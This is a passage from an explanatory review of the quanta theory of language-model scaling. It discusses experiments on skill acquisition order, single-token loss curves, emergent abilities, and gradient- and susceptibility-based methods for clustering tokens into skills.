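The transition is fairly gradual. With r₀ = 0.001, a skill takes 4.7 units of time to reach 10% of its full strength and another 4.4 to reach 90%, so the rise takes almost as long as the wait before it. It looks like a jump on a graph whose logarithmic time axis covers several orders of magnitude. Adding up these gradual curves still gives the exponents of the quanta theory.

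To test the model, Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network trained on a single subtask, then predicted when a network trained on five subtasks would begin to learn each of them. The predictions were close, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each subtask, because several neurons contributed and some learned slowly. In a transformer, too, the time at which each skill appeared was inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

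### Skills that compete during training

Independent skills can affect one another through the optimizer. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would have taken if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. It began to improve quickly only when the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

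Their explanation uses a simpler optimizer related to Adam, which moves every weight by the same fixed amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. At first, the common task has a much larger gradient and determines the direction for nearly every weight. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient shrinks to almost nothing. The rarer task then determines the directions, and the network learns it at full speed however rare it is. In the extreme case, every skill takes equally long to learn, so learning the first hundred skills takes a hundred times as long as learning the first. The exponent for training steps is then α instead of α/(α+1).

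Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam, and the best settings generally gave exponents between these two values. For α = 0.4, that range is 0.29 to 0.4, which would explain much but not all of the excess in the original experiment.

We may therefore be able to tell from the order in which skills appear which are more common, but we cannot tell from their timing how much more common they are unless we know the optimizer's effect. The domino effect also makes it harder to tell whether one skill depends on another. Liu and colleagues saw similar sequences when one task was built from others, so a skill that starts to improve just as another is completed may or may not depend on it.

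### Skills that build on other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, changed the parity task so that some skills depend on others. In compositional multitask sparse parity, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the task bits in the subtasks they select. The subtasks share no task bits. The main experiment used four simple subtasks of four bits each and a composite task that required the parity of all 16 bits.

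Of 40 networks trained on the four simple subtasks and the composite task in equal proportions, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 billion examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned it much faster than networks with one. This fits the proposed explanation that the first layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, which is far easier than finding a 16-bit parity directly.

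Frequency of use alone does not always determine when a network learns a skill. All five tasks were equally common, but the network learned the composite task last and could not learn it when the other four were missing from the data.

Dependence also breaks the simple formula for dividing the loss. Suppose a network has learned all five tasks in the proposed way. It uses each simple parity on 40% of inputs: the 20% for that parity alone and the 20% that are composite. It uses the skill of combining parities only on the composite 20%. Multiplying each skill's frequency by the loss it removes and adding the results gives 180% of the actual loss reduction, because the formula counts the composite inputs five times. Splitting the credit for those inputs equally among the five skills gives 24% of the reduction to each simple parity and 4% to the combining skill. The total is now correct, but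 the combining skill gets only a small share even though every correct composite answer needs it.

### Why small models lose rare skills

In the quanta theory, a small model learns the most common skills until it runs out of capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that small models begin to learn rare tasks and then lose them.

Their toy setting is a mixture of 32 tasks that involve predicting numbers. Each task has many features, some of which reduce its loss more than others, and a network of width N can represent N features across all tasks. They proved that the best network represents the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the loss the feature removes on that task. For example, a feature that removes 1% of the loss on a task with a frequency of 50% has a utility of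 0.005, which is higher than the 0.004 of a feature that removes all the loss on a task with a frequency of 0.4%. A narrow network may therefore keep improving on common tasks while it fails completely on rare ones.

To observe the forgetting, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for long stretches of training, in one case 1,280 steps, and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks improved after each batch but lost the gain before the next one. Wider networks kept some of the gain and improved further with the next batch.

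They then tried the same idea in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted short artificial sequences into this text for two invented tasks, one of which was to compare tokens according to a hidden order. Larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks and could also answer examples left out of training. Loss was higher when the same total number of examples appeared in widely spaced groups.

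Huang and colleagues found a possible explanation in the gradients. They measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the gradient for the comparison task, on the neurons most involved in that task. A score of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The average was 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and practically zero in a 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text was therefore more likely to disturb the task in the smaller model. If larger models keep more from each encounter with a rare skill, they may also need fewer examples of it. That could help explain why they learn more from the same text, a question the original quanta theory leaves open.

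### What the designers built in

Multitask sparse parity shows that the mechanism behind the quanta theory is possible, because separate skills with power-law frequencies can produce a smooth, roughly power-law loss curve in a real neural network. The networks learned the subtasks at different times, roughly in order of frequency, which is a finding because nothing forced them to.

But the designers chose the power law, limited each input to one subtask, and used parity, for which partial knowledge does not reduce the loss. The experiments therefore cannot show that language has any of these properties. On the parity task, the losses of a partly trained network cluster near 0 and 1 bit, whereas Michaud and colleagues found no such clusters in the losses of the Pythia models. Polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several skills, could explain this difference, but so could gradual learning.

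The tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted come closer to real conditions, because the models learned them alongside ordinary language. But the tasks were deliberately unlike anything in normal text, which made their frequency easy to control. An experimenter can't set the frequency of a skill like working out what a character wants in the same way, because it draws on much of what a model knows about language and people.

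## Loss curves of single tokens in real models

The nearest counterpart to a parity subtask in ordinary text is a single token in its context. Researchers can record the loss on that token at many model sizes or points in training and look for the sudden drop that a newly learned skill should cause.

### The spread of losses across tokens

In the Pythia measurements by Michaud and colleagues, losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most to the mean. The share of tokens with near-zero loss grew both during training and with model size.

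In its simplest form, the quanta theory predicts that token losses have two peaks, one at low loss for tokens whose quantum the model has learned and one at high loss for the rest. The Pythia losses had no second peak, but this is only weak evidence against the theory. In the version where tokens with an unlearned quantum have higher loss the rarer that quantum is, the high-loss peak would spread over many bits. Chance also spreads out the losses, because even a perfect predictor has a loss of 6.6 bits whenever a continuation with a 1% probability occurs.

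The distribution of losses in one model therefore can't show whether that model learned in steps. Following the same token across models is more informative because the context and the correct answer stay fixed.

### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Suppose a text names the capital of Burkina Faso, and the next token to predict after "Ouaga" is "dougou". Predicting it requires little more than having memorised the name. If the quanta theory is right, this token is monogenic, and its loss should stay high in small models and drop sharply at the size where models first learn the name.

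Suppose a story reads: "Tom put his keys in the drawer and went out. Marta moved them to the basket. When Tom came back, he looked for them in the". The next word is "drawer". A model that can predict only that a noun comes next might have a loss of 10 bits. Narrowing the options to the two containers in the story might reduce this to 1 bit, and working out where Tom thinks the keys are might remove most of the last bit. The token is polygenic, and its loss would fall in stages if models learned these skills at different sizes. Reasoning about Tom's belief would account for about a tenth of the loss reduction, although the correct answer depends on it.

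Michaud and colleagues inferred that most tokens are polygenic because the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes of Pythia model. This inference depends on a larger model having all the quanta of a smaller one plus some new ones, so that each further improvement comes from another quantum. As they acknowledge, larger models may instead predict the same token in a different way. Each curve also has only seven points, one per model, which is too few to tell whether the loss falls in steps or gradually.

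Learning one skill before another can make predictions worse for a while. A model that tracks where the keys are, but not what Tom knows, would favour "basket", and its loss on "drawer" would rise. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a similar effect in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The model had to choose between the two names to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Its accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while its mean loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. The model seems to learn to copy names from the context before it learns to suppress the repeated one.

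### Retraining from other random starts

A sharp drop at one model size may be an accident of one training run. The random initial weights and the order of the training text affect what a model learns, so a single model may do unusually well on a token by chance. Michaud and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 and suggested comparing several runs at each size.

Michaud described such a check in his January 2026 essay. Many of the sharp drops became less sharp when the same model was retrained from other random starts, so the sharpness of the curves for some tokens that had looked monogenic was probably due to noise.

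Softening doesn't rule out sudden learning, however. Suppose that at some model size, half the runs have a loss of 8 bits on a token and the other half have zero. The average is 4 bits, which suggests a half-learned skill even though no run has half-learned it. To tell sudden learning from gradual learning, researchers need the distribution of losses across runs as well as the average.

### Fitting one drop to every token

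A much larger study supports a more abrupt picture. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted the loss on each validation token i with a single S-shaped drop:

loss at step t ≈ L + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises from 0 to 1. Each token has its own four constants. L is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, τ is the step at its centre (the "learning time"), and λ is its sharpness.

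In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average of the fitted curves closely matched the real mean loss. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and aligned their drops in loss, and the average curves of the groups had very similar shapes. The groups differed mainly in size, with the number of tokens falling roughly as a power law of learning time. This distribution of learning times and one shared curve shape were enough to reproduce the rate at which the mean loss fell. The same procedure worked in 50 runs that varied the amount of data and 60 that varied the size of the model.

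Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to speed up training. They favoured samples with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss then fell 11% faster.

These results seem to conflict with the claim that most tokens improve at several scales, but much of the conflict may come from the fitted formula, which allows only one drop per token. A token that improves in two stages still gets one drop, and a token that improves slowly gets one wide drop. Errors on different tokens can cancel in the average, so a good match to the mean loss is only weak evidence that the individual curves are accurate. Wang and colleagues present the S-curve as a simple way to extract the dominant event from a noisy curve, which allows for smaller events as well.

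They also compared three runs with different random seeds and found that the loss on the same token fell at similar times. But the curves they show are representative examples, so we can't tell from them how many of the sharp drops in Pythia were noise. The two checks also differ, since one follows tokens through the training of a single model and the other compares models.

The fits give the time of each token's main improvement and an estimate of its size. This is enough to divide the loss reduction by when it happened, but not by skill, because a model may learn thousands of unrelated things at the same time.

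### Whether sudden abilities come from the metric

The argument about single tokens is part of a wider dispute over emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness often comes from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

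| Probability of each token | Loss per token (bits) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 34.9% |

The loss per token falls steadily from the first row, but the score stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. A researcher who saw only the score might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

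If a token is polygenic, its smooth loss curve may be an average over several abrupt improvements, so a smooth curve under a better metric doesn't show that the underlying learning is smooth. But this explanation would fit any smooth curve, so it isn't evidence for the quanta theory.

Other researchers have found jumps that survive a change of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that performance on some tasks stays at the level of random guessing until a model's mean loss reaches a threshold. They found this threshold with continuous metrics too. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves left some cases unexplained. By their count, 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, remained abrupt.

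Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, take a third position, that the jumps are real but the size at which a model jumps is partly luck. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a jump too. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

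They also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, randomly reset part of the final layers in each, and continued training them on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and the distribution of their losses on the exam questions also had two peaks. Above 20%, every copy did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large reliably reached that level with only 10%.

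The distribution of loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 copies. Copies with nearly the same mean loss could thus differ in whether they had acquired a skill. That skill was mainly producing a valid answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models acquire more complex abilities. It does suggest why sharp drops in loss on single tokens might look gradual when averaged over seeds, since each run can learn suddenly but at a different model size.

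### Dividing one token's loss among directions

If most tokens depend on several skills, sorting tokens by their loss curves will mix those skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this by splitting each token's curve into several before sorting. The method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), extends loss change allocation, an earlier method by Lan and colleagues.

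Loss change allocation divides a change in loss among the model's weights. Between two nearby checkpoints (saved copies of the model), each weight's contribution is roughly its gradient times its change in value. Suppose a model has two weights with gradients 3 and −1, and training lowers the first weight by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.05. The first contributes 3 × (−0.02) = −0.06 and the second contributes −1 × 0.05 = −0.05, so the loss falls by about 0.11.

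A skill is unlikely to depend on one weight alone. POLCA therefore divides the change among directions, each of which is a combination of many weights. In its first-order form, the formula for a token x is

change in loss on x ≈ sum over directions b of [b · g(x)] × [b · (θ′ − θ)]

Here θ and θ′ are the weights at the two checkpoints, and g(x) is the gradient of the loss on x at the first checkpoint. Each b is a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others, and the dot product with b measures how far a list of numbers extends along b. The first bracket therefore gives how steeply the loss on x changes along b, and the second gives how far training moved the weights along b.

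The result depends on which directions the researcher chooses. In the example with two weights, the researcher could instead choose one direction that raises both weights equally and another that raises the first while lowering the second. The contributions would then be +0.03 and −0.14, which still add up to −0.11, but the first is now positive.

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions by curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. At regular intervals in training, they find the direction in which the mean loss curves most sharply, at right angles to those already chosen. They discard any direction along which the mean loss rose over the whole of training, because models often just oscillate along directions of high curvature. The full method also corrects for curvature, but this made little difference.

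They then add up the contributions over time to get one curve for each pair of token and direction. For each direction, they drop the tokens whose curves rose and cluster the rest by curve shape. A token can therefore belong to different clusters for different directions, as a polygenic token should.

### What POLCA found in arithmetic and Wikipedia

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested a task with known skills, training a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. In 457 + 168 = 0625, the model has to predict the four digits of the answer. The 2 and the 6 both require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, while the final 5 does not. Predicting the digit at each position is one skill, and carrying is another that applies at more than one position.

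Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the positions, which the model learned at different times, but did not separate tokens that involve a carry from those that don't. The table shows the purest "carry" cluster that each method found. Purity is the fraction of a cluster's tokens that involve a carry. A hidden breakthrough is an acceleration in a cluster's curves after the mean loss has levelled off.

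| Method | Purity of best carry cluster | Share of carry tokens in that cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Loss change allocation by weight | 0.79 | 0.77 | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3% |
| POLCA, first-order form | 0.95 | 0.77 | 31% |
| POLCA | 0.97 | 0.74 | 36% |

With random digits, about 47% of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so a purity of 0.51 is barely better than chance. POLCA's much higher purity of 0.97 shows that the training history can contain information about a second skill even when it isn't visible in the loss curve.

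The row for random directions shows that a cluster can identify a skill well while accounting for almost none of the change in loss. Fifty random directions in a space of 9.5 million dimensions would on average account for only about one part in 190,000 of that change, yet they were enough to find a cluster with a purity of 0.90. POLCA also produces a separate set of clusters for each direction, so it has more chances to find a pure one than a single sorting by loss curve does. The curvature-based directions are much better at finding late breakthroughs, but even their contributions add up to the full change in loss only if training moved the model almost entirely along the chosen directions.

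The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. Most of the clusters were based on grammar. One contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and rose on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Because movement along one direction can lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others, a direction's share of the total loss reduction may understate its effect on both groups.

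The labelling method partly explains why the clusters look grammatical. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled clusters automatically by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three before it, then refined the labels by reading examples. A cluster whose tokens depended on a character's beliefs would probably have had no simple part-of-speech label. They acknowledge that the unlabelled clusters probably include other interpretable skills.

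Both models are tiny, and the method needs checkpoints close together because the formula assumes small steps. In the Wikipedia experiment, they were 200 steps apart. Calculating curvature also takes a lot of compute for large models. The main open question is how to choose the directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that one direction of high curvature may mix several concepts, and that directions not at right angles to each other might separate them better. The loss would then no longer divide neatly among the directions.

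### The order in which models acquire skills

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which holds that models learn simple skills before the skills built from them, in an order that is largely the same across models. We would have little reason to expect a shared order if skills were only a product of the chosen directions or of chance in training.

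They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that combine them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, about every 20 billion training tokens. They counted a task as acquired when a model first reached 80% accuracy on it.

The tasks emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Copying came early, as did simple cases of working out which person a word refers to. Changes of letter case or word form came next, along with translation, and the hardest and most composite tasks came last. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and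 in 3 before both.

The agreement is much weaker when a task counts as acquired once a model reaches a fixed fraction of its own best score. Liu and colleagues suggest that this measure is misleading for weak models, which can reach a fraction of a low score without being able to do the task. Their own measure requires exactly correct answers, so tasks with longer answers may seem to be acquired late, for the reason that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. It also treats tasks that a model never acquired as acquired last, which raises the correlation if the models all fail on the same hard tasks.

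Even so, the result suggests that the order depends mostly on the tasks and on what different collections of text have in common. Random variation between seeds may still move a skill slightly earlier or later without changing its place in a long sequence. The result can't be used to estimate how much any skill lowers the loss, because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on purpose-built tasks, not how often ordinary text requires each skill.

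### Discrete units with prerequisites

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revise the quanta theory to explain why the order isn't simply a matter of frequency. They define a quantum's priority as

priority = p / κ

where p is the fraction of examples that need it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Learning one quantum can lower κ for another, so a rare skill may come early if its parts are already in place.

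They tested this on parity tasks arranged in a hierarchy. In some tasks, the network had to combine two parities, a and b, into an answer that is 0 only when both are 1. A network that predicts from only the overall frequency of the answers has a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute b, it can predict the answer with certainty when b is 0 but only at chance when b is 1, so its average loss is 0.5 bits. In one such task, the loss paused near 0.5 and then collapsed when the network learned the other parity. A polygenic token should show this staircase. The credit each parity gets also depends on the order of learning, since the first one learned removes 0.31 bits and the second removes 0.5.

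The order depended on the mix of examples. The network learned the simple tasks first when the composite tasks built on them were only slightly more common, but it learned most of the composite tasks directly when they were five times as common. Two models could therefore learn the same ability in different ways if it came up at different rates in their training texts.

Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a transformer trained to write numbers in English, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. For each prediction, they estimated how much each stretch of training had reduced its loss, then explained these reductions with a small set of units. They assumed that each prediction either uses a unit or doesn't, but made no assumptions about timing. The procedure found 13 candidate units. The network acquired three almost at once and most of the others in separate bursts between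 about steps 250 and 1,500. A simplified model built from the units matched the original's predictions 85% of the time.

Number names follow a short list of rules, which makes them a favourable case for discrete units. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the approach on ordinary text. They expect that some complex skills there may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

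## Grouping tokens by their gradients

Sorting tokens by their loss curves takes many saved copies of a model, or several models of different sizes. Michaud and colleagues also devised Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), which needs only one finished model. It groups tokens whose gradients point in similar directions, on the assumption that the model predicts them in the same way. Researchers who study the inside of networks usually start by choosing a component or behaviour to explain. Michaud and colleagues presented QDG as an automatic way to find the behaviours worth explaining.

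### How QDG works

Michaud and colleagues first chose 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test set for their main run. They kept only tokens on which Pythia-70M, then the smallest Pythia model, had a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the right token a probability above 90%. They used low-loss tokens because a model has no working mechanism for predictions it gets wrong, and because they expected these tokens to be monogenic more often than others. They also dropped any token that completed a run of three tokens found earlier in the context, because the model could predict it by copying. Such tokens were common, and QDG had grouped them badly in early experiments.

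Next, they computed the gradient of the loss on each token separately. They included only the weights in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and in the feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own. They left out the weights that convert tokens to internal numbers and back, partly because the gradients for these weights might mainly reflect the input and output tokens.

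They then divided each gradient by its own length, which leaves only its direction. Suppose a model has four weights, two in a module that continues number sequences and two in a module that places line breaks. Token 1 has the gradient (3, 4, 0, 0), token 2 has (4, 3, 0, 0) and token 3 has (0, 0, 5, 12). Dividing by length turns the first two into (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). Their dot product is 0.96, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product of either one with token 3 is zero. QDG converts these values to angular similarities:

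similarity = 1 − angle / 180°

Identical directions score 1, directions at right angles score 0.5 and opposite directions score 0. Tokens 1 and 2 are 16° apart and score 0.91, while tokens 1 and 3 score 0.5.

The last step is spectral clustering. It starts from a network that links every pair of tokens, with stronger links between more similar tokens. The algorithm gives each token coordinates that place strongly linked tokens close together, then splits the tokens into the number of groups the researcher chose. A sample of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs, and computing their similarities took a few hours on one graphics processor. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, and each gradient has more entries in a larger model, so larger samples and models require much more computation.

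### When similar gradients mean a shared mechanism

If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, changing the weights in that module should affect the loss on both, probably in similar ways. The weights in modules it doesn't use should have gradients near zero. Michaud and colleagues describe gradient similarity as a crude proxy for whether the model uses the same modules on two tokens. Simple algebra shows where this proxy can fail.

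Take a single layer at a single position in the text. Let a be the list of numbers entering the layer, and d the rates at which the loss changes with the numbers leaving it. The gradient for the weight from input i to output j is a(i) × d(j), so the dot product of the gradients for two tokens is

g₁ · g₂ = (a₁ · a₂) × (d₁ · d₂)

A full network adds up many such terms. Each term is large and positive only if both the inputs and the changes that would improve the output are similar, so it isn't enough for two tokens to use the same module.

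One skill can therefore end up in several clusters. A model may use the same layer to recall that Lima is in Peru and that Oslo is in Norway, but with unrelated inputs and outputs, so the gradients may hardly overlap. Separating them may be harmless if each fact is its own quantum. Splitting is more of a problem for a general skill such as working out what a character believes, because the characters, objects and words differ from story to story.

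Different skills can also end up in one cluster, because QDG inherently tends to group tokens by the word they predict. The rates in d are computed backward from the model's output, starting with a signal to raise the score of the correct token and lower the scores of the others. Two predictions with the same correct token share much of this signal, even if the model made them for different reasons. Leaving out the output weights doesn't remove the shared signal, because it passes back through every layer.

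Using easy tokens also complicates the grouping. When a model already gives the right token a probability of 95%, the gradient describes how to shift the remaining 5% to that token. The model might use the same mechanism to predict "States" after "United" in two passages, but the gradients would differ if the most likely alternative were "Kingdom" in one and "Nations" in the other. Unrelated skills may also share weights, as they would under superposition.

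Unlike the POLCA curves of Kangaslahti and colleagues, a gradient taken at the end of training also does not show when the model learned something.

### What the clusters contained

Michaud and colleagues grouped the tokens into 400 clusters, averaging 25 tokens each. Many of the clusters, but not all, showed a coherent behaviour. In one of the most striking, the model had to continue a numerical sequence. Another contained line breaks in fixed-width text, where the model had to track the line's length. Neither cluster is easy to explain by the words alone, since the correct answers in the first are many different numbers and most line breaks in ordinary text have nothing to do with width.

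Most clusters, however, contained predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues read the examples and judged that those in a cluster usually also shared a reason for that token, such as the same construction before it. They did not compare the clusters with a simple sorting by the predicted token and the few tokens before it, so it's hard to tell how much the gradients added in these cases.

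Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. They relaxed the threshold to a loss of 1 bit, or a probability of one half, and again asked for 400 clusters. Many reflected stock patterns, such as "time" after "Once upon a", a comma after an opening phrase like "A few moments later", and the quotation mark that begins a reply. A more interesting cluster contained nouns that referred back to something already in the story, such as the wagon that Tim got back or the letter from grandma. None of the four clusters they published concerns what characters want, fear or promise, although the stories are full of such things. Four out of 400 is too few to say what the rest contained.

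Other researchers have used gradient clusters to choose behaviours, then traced the circuits behind those behaviours inside a model. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compresses the gradients of whole training examples and clusters the examples by them. It treats each cluster as a "mode", such as one of several search methods for the same number puzzle, and conditions the model on these modes. A cluster can be useful for this purpose even if it isn't an indivisible skill.

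### The sizes of the clusters

If the quanta theory is right and each cluster is a quantum, the cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the use frequencies. A log-log plot of cluster size against rank should then be a straight line with slope −(α+1), or about −1.08 for the Pythia models.

The graph depends on how many clusters the researcher chooses, and the theory doesn't specify a number. Michaud and colleagues drew the graph for many different numbers of clusters and measured the slope of the outer edge that the curves formed together. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was −1.24. They estimated the uncertainty to be at least 0.2, so the result agrees with the prediction.

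The test is weak because small differences in slope imply very large differences in how many quanta a model must learn to reduce its loss. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an α of 0.24, which means a model would need about 18 times as many quanta to halve its reducible loss. With the predicted slope, the factor would be 4,200. If the slope of −1.24 is off by 0.2 in either direction, the factor could be anywhere from about 5 to more than 30 million.

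The sample was also very small for this purpose. At the frequencies the theory predicts, 10,000 random tokens would include about five uses of the hundredth quantum and, on average, less than one of the thousandth. Filtering out the hard and copied tokens would raise those figures, but even if it tripled them, many clusters in the measured range would contain only a handful of tokens.

Michaud and colleagues examined the bias of their method in two ways. First, they applied QDG to 10,000 multitask sparse parity inputs that a trained network answered almost perfectly. They had set the subtask frequencies themselves, so they knew the true slope. Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but QDG gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4. That error of 0.3 is nearly twice the gap between the measured and predicted slopes for language. If the method made the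 language slope too shallow by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.5, far from the prediction.

Second, they replaced the gradients with random points. They invented 1,000 subtasks, each with its own centre in a high-dimensional space and its tokens scattered around that centre. The clusters looked most like those from the language model when the scatter was so heavy that two tokens from the same subtask had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2. The curves also reproduced a sag and a sudden drop that a clean power law would not have. The measured slope rose and fell with the true one but was off by about 0.2, which is the source of the stated uncertainty. The irregular curves are therefore compatible with a power law in the underlying skills but provide little support for one.

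### Why cluster size is not a share of the loss

Counting the tokens in each cluster would not divide the loss, even if the clusters were perfect, because learning to predict some tokens reduces the loss more than learning to predict others. Suppose commas make up 5% of a text and "States" makes up one token in 3,000. A word-frequency baseline has a loss of about 3 nats on each comma and 8 on each "States". If a model predicts both almost perfectly, a cluster of 100 commas accounts for about 300 nats of loss reduction, and a cluster of 100 uses of "States" accounts for about 800. This is the easiest problem to fix, because a researcher could record the baseline loss on every token and add up the differences.

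The selection of tokens is harder to fix. If a model lowers the loss on a token from 10 bits to 3, it still gives that token a probability of only one eighth, so QDG would leave the token out. Much of the benefit of understanding people probably comes from tokens like this. Knowing that a character is jealous makes some remarks much more likely than others, but it rarely makes the next word more than 90% certain. QDG also filters out copied text, so copying would barely count in a tally of the clusters, even though it is common and lowers the loss a lot.

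Each token also goes into exactly one cluster. Predicting the word "drawer" in the story of Tom's keys depends on several skills, including some grasp of what Tom knows. QDG might group it with other nouns that refer back to the context, and would then attribute the whole loss reduction to the skill of referring back.

Researchers also have to choose the number of clusters. With 100 clusters instead of 400, the average cluster would contain four times as many tokens and seem to account for four times as much loss, even though the model hadn't changed. Spectral clustering returns the requested number of clusters even when the tokens vary continuously, so the clusters can't show that a model's skills are discrete.

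### Grouping tokens by how the model responds to disturbance

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the main successor to QDG, removes some of these choices. It groups tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how the prediction of a token is related to each part of a network. The paper compares this method to inferring a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs.

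The method makes many slightly disturbed copies of a trained model and measures which tokens' losses change together. Suppose that disturbing one attention head (a unit within an attention layer) raises the mean loss a little in some copies and a lot in others. If the loss on a closing bracket rises by more than the mean whenever the damage is large, the bracket probably depends on that head more than most tokens do. Repeating this for every part of the network gives each token a profile with one number per part. The method then groups tokens with similar profiles.

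The formula for one token and one part C is

susceptibility = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is the weights of a disturbed copy, ℓ(w) is its loss on the token, and L(w) is its mean loss over the text. φ(w) is the rise in mean loss from moving the weights in C while holding the others at their trained values. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

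As a simplified example, suppose three copies differ from the original in only one head, and φ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the loss on a bracket exceeds the mean loss by 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the covariance is 0.013 and the susceptibility is −0.013. If the excesses are 0.4, 0.2 and 0 instead, the susceptibility is +0.013. If the excess is the same in every copy, the susceptibility is zero.

The disturbances are random but not arbitrary. Gordon and colleagues draw the copies with a probability proportional to

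exp[−nβ × L(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²]

where w* is the trained model and nβ and γ are constants that they choose. The first term favours copies that still predict well, and the second keeps them close to the original. They took 400 draws per model. To check that the first term mattered, they set nβ to zero, which leaves plain random noise. The smallest model then gave 288 clusters instead of 510, and the quotation marks that open a quotation no longer separated from those that close one.

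To a first approximation, the covariance also describes how part C would respond if the token became slightly more common in the training data. Gordon and colleagues used this to connect the profiles to patterns in the text. In their theory, the true probabilities of the next token break down into a set of patterns, or modes, and each token's profile is a weighted sum of the model's responses to those modes, minus a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and so similar profiles.

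The reverse doesn't always hold, because two tokens may have similar profiles when the model hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes them. Computing the modes of real text would also require the true probabilities, which are unknown, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis. But the theory allows a token to depend on several patterns at once, unlike the simplest version of the quanta theory.

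### Finding the 510 clusters

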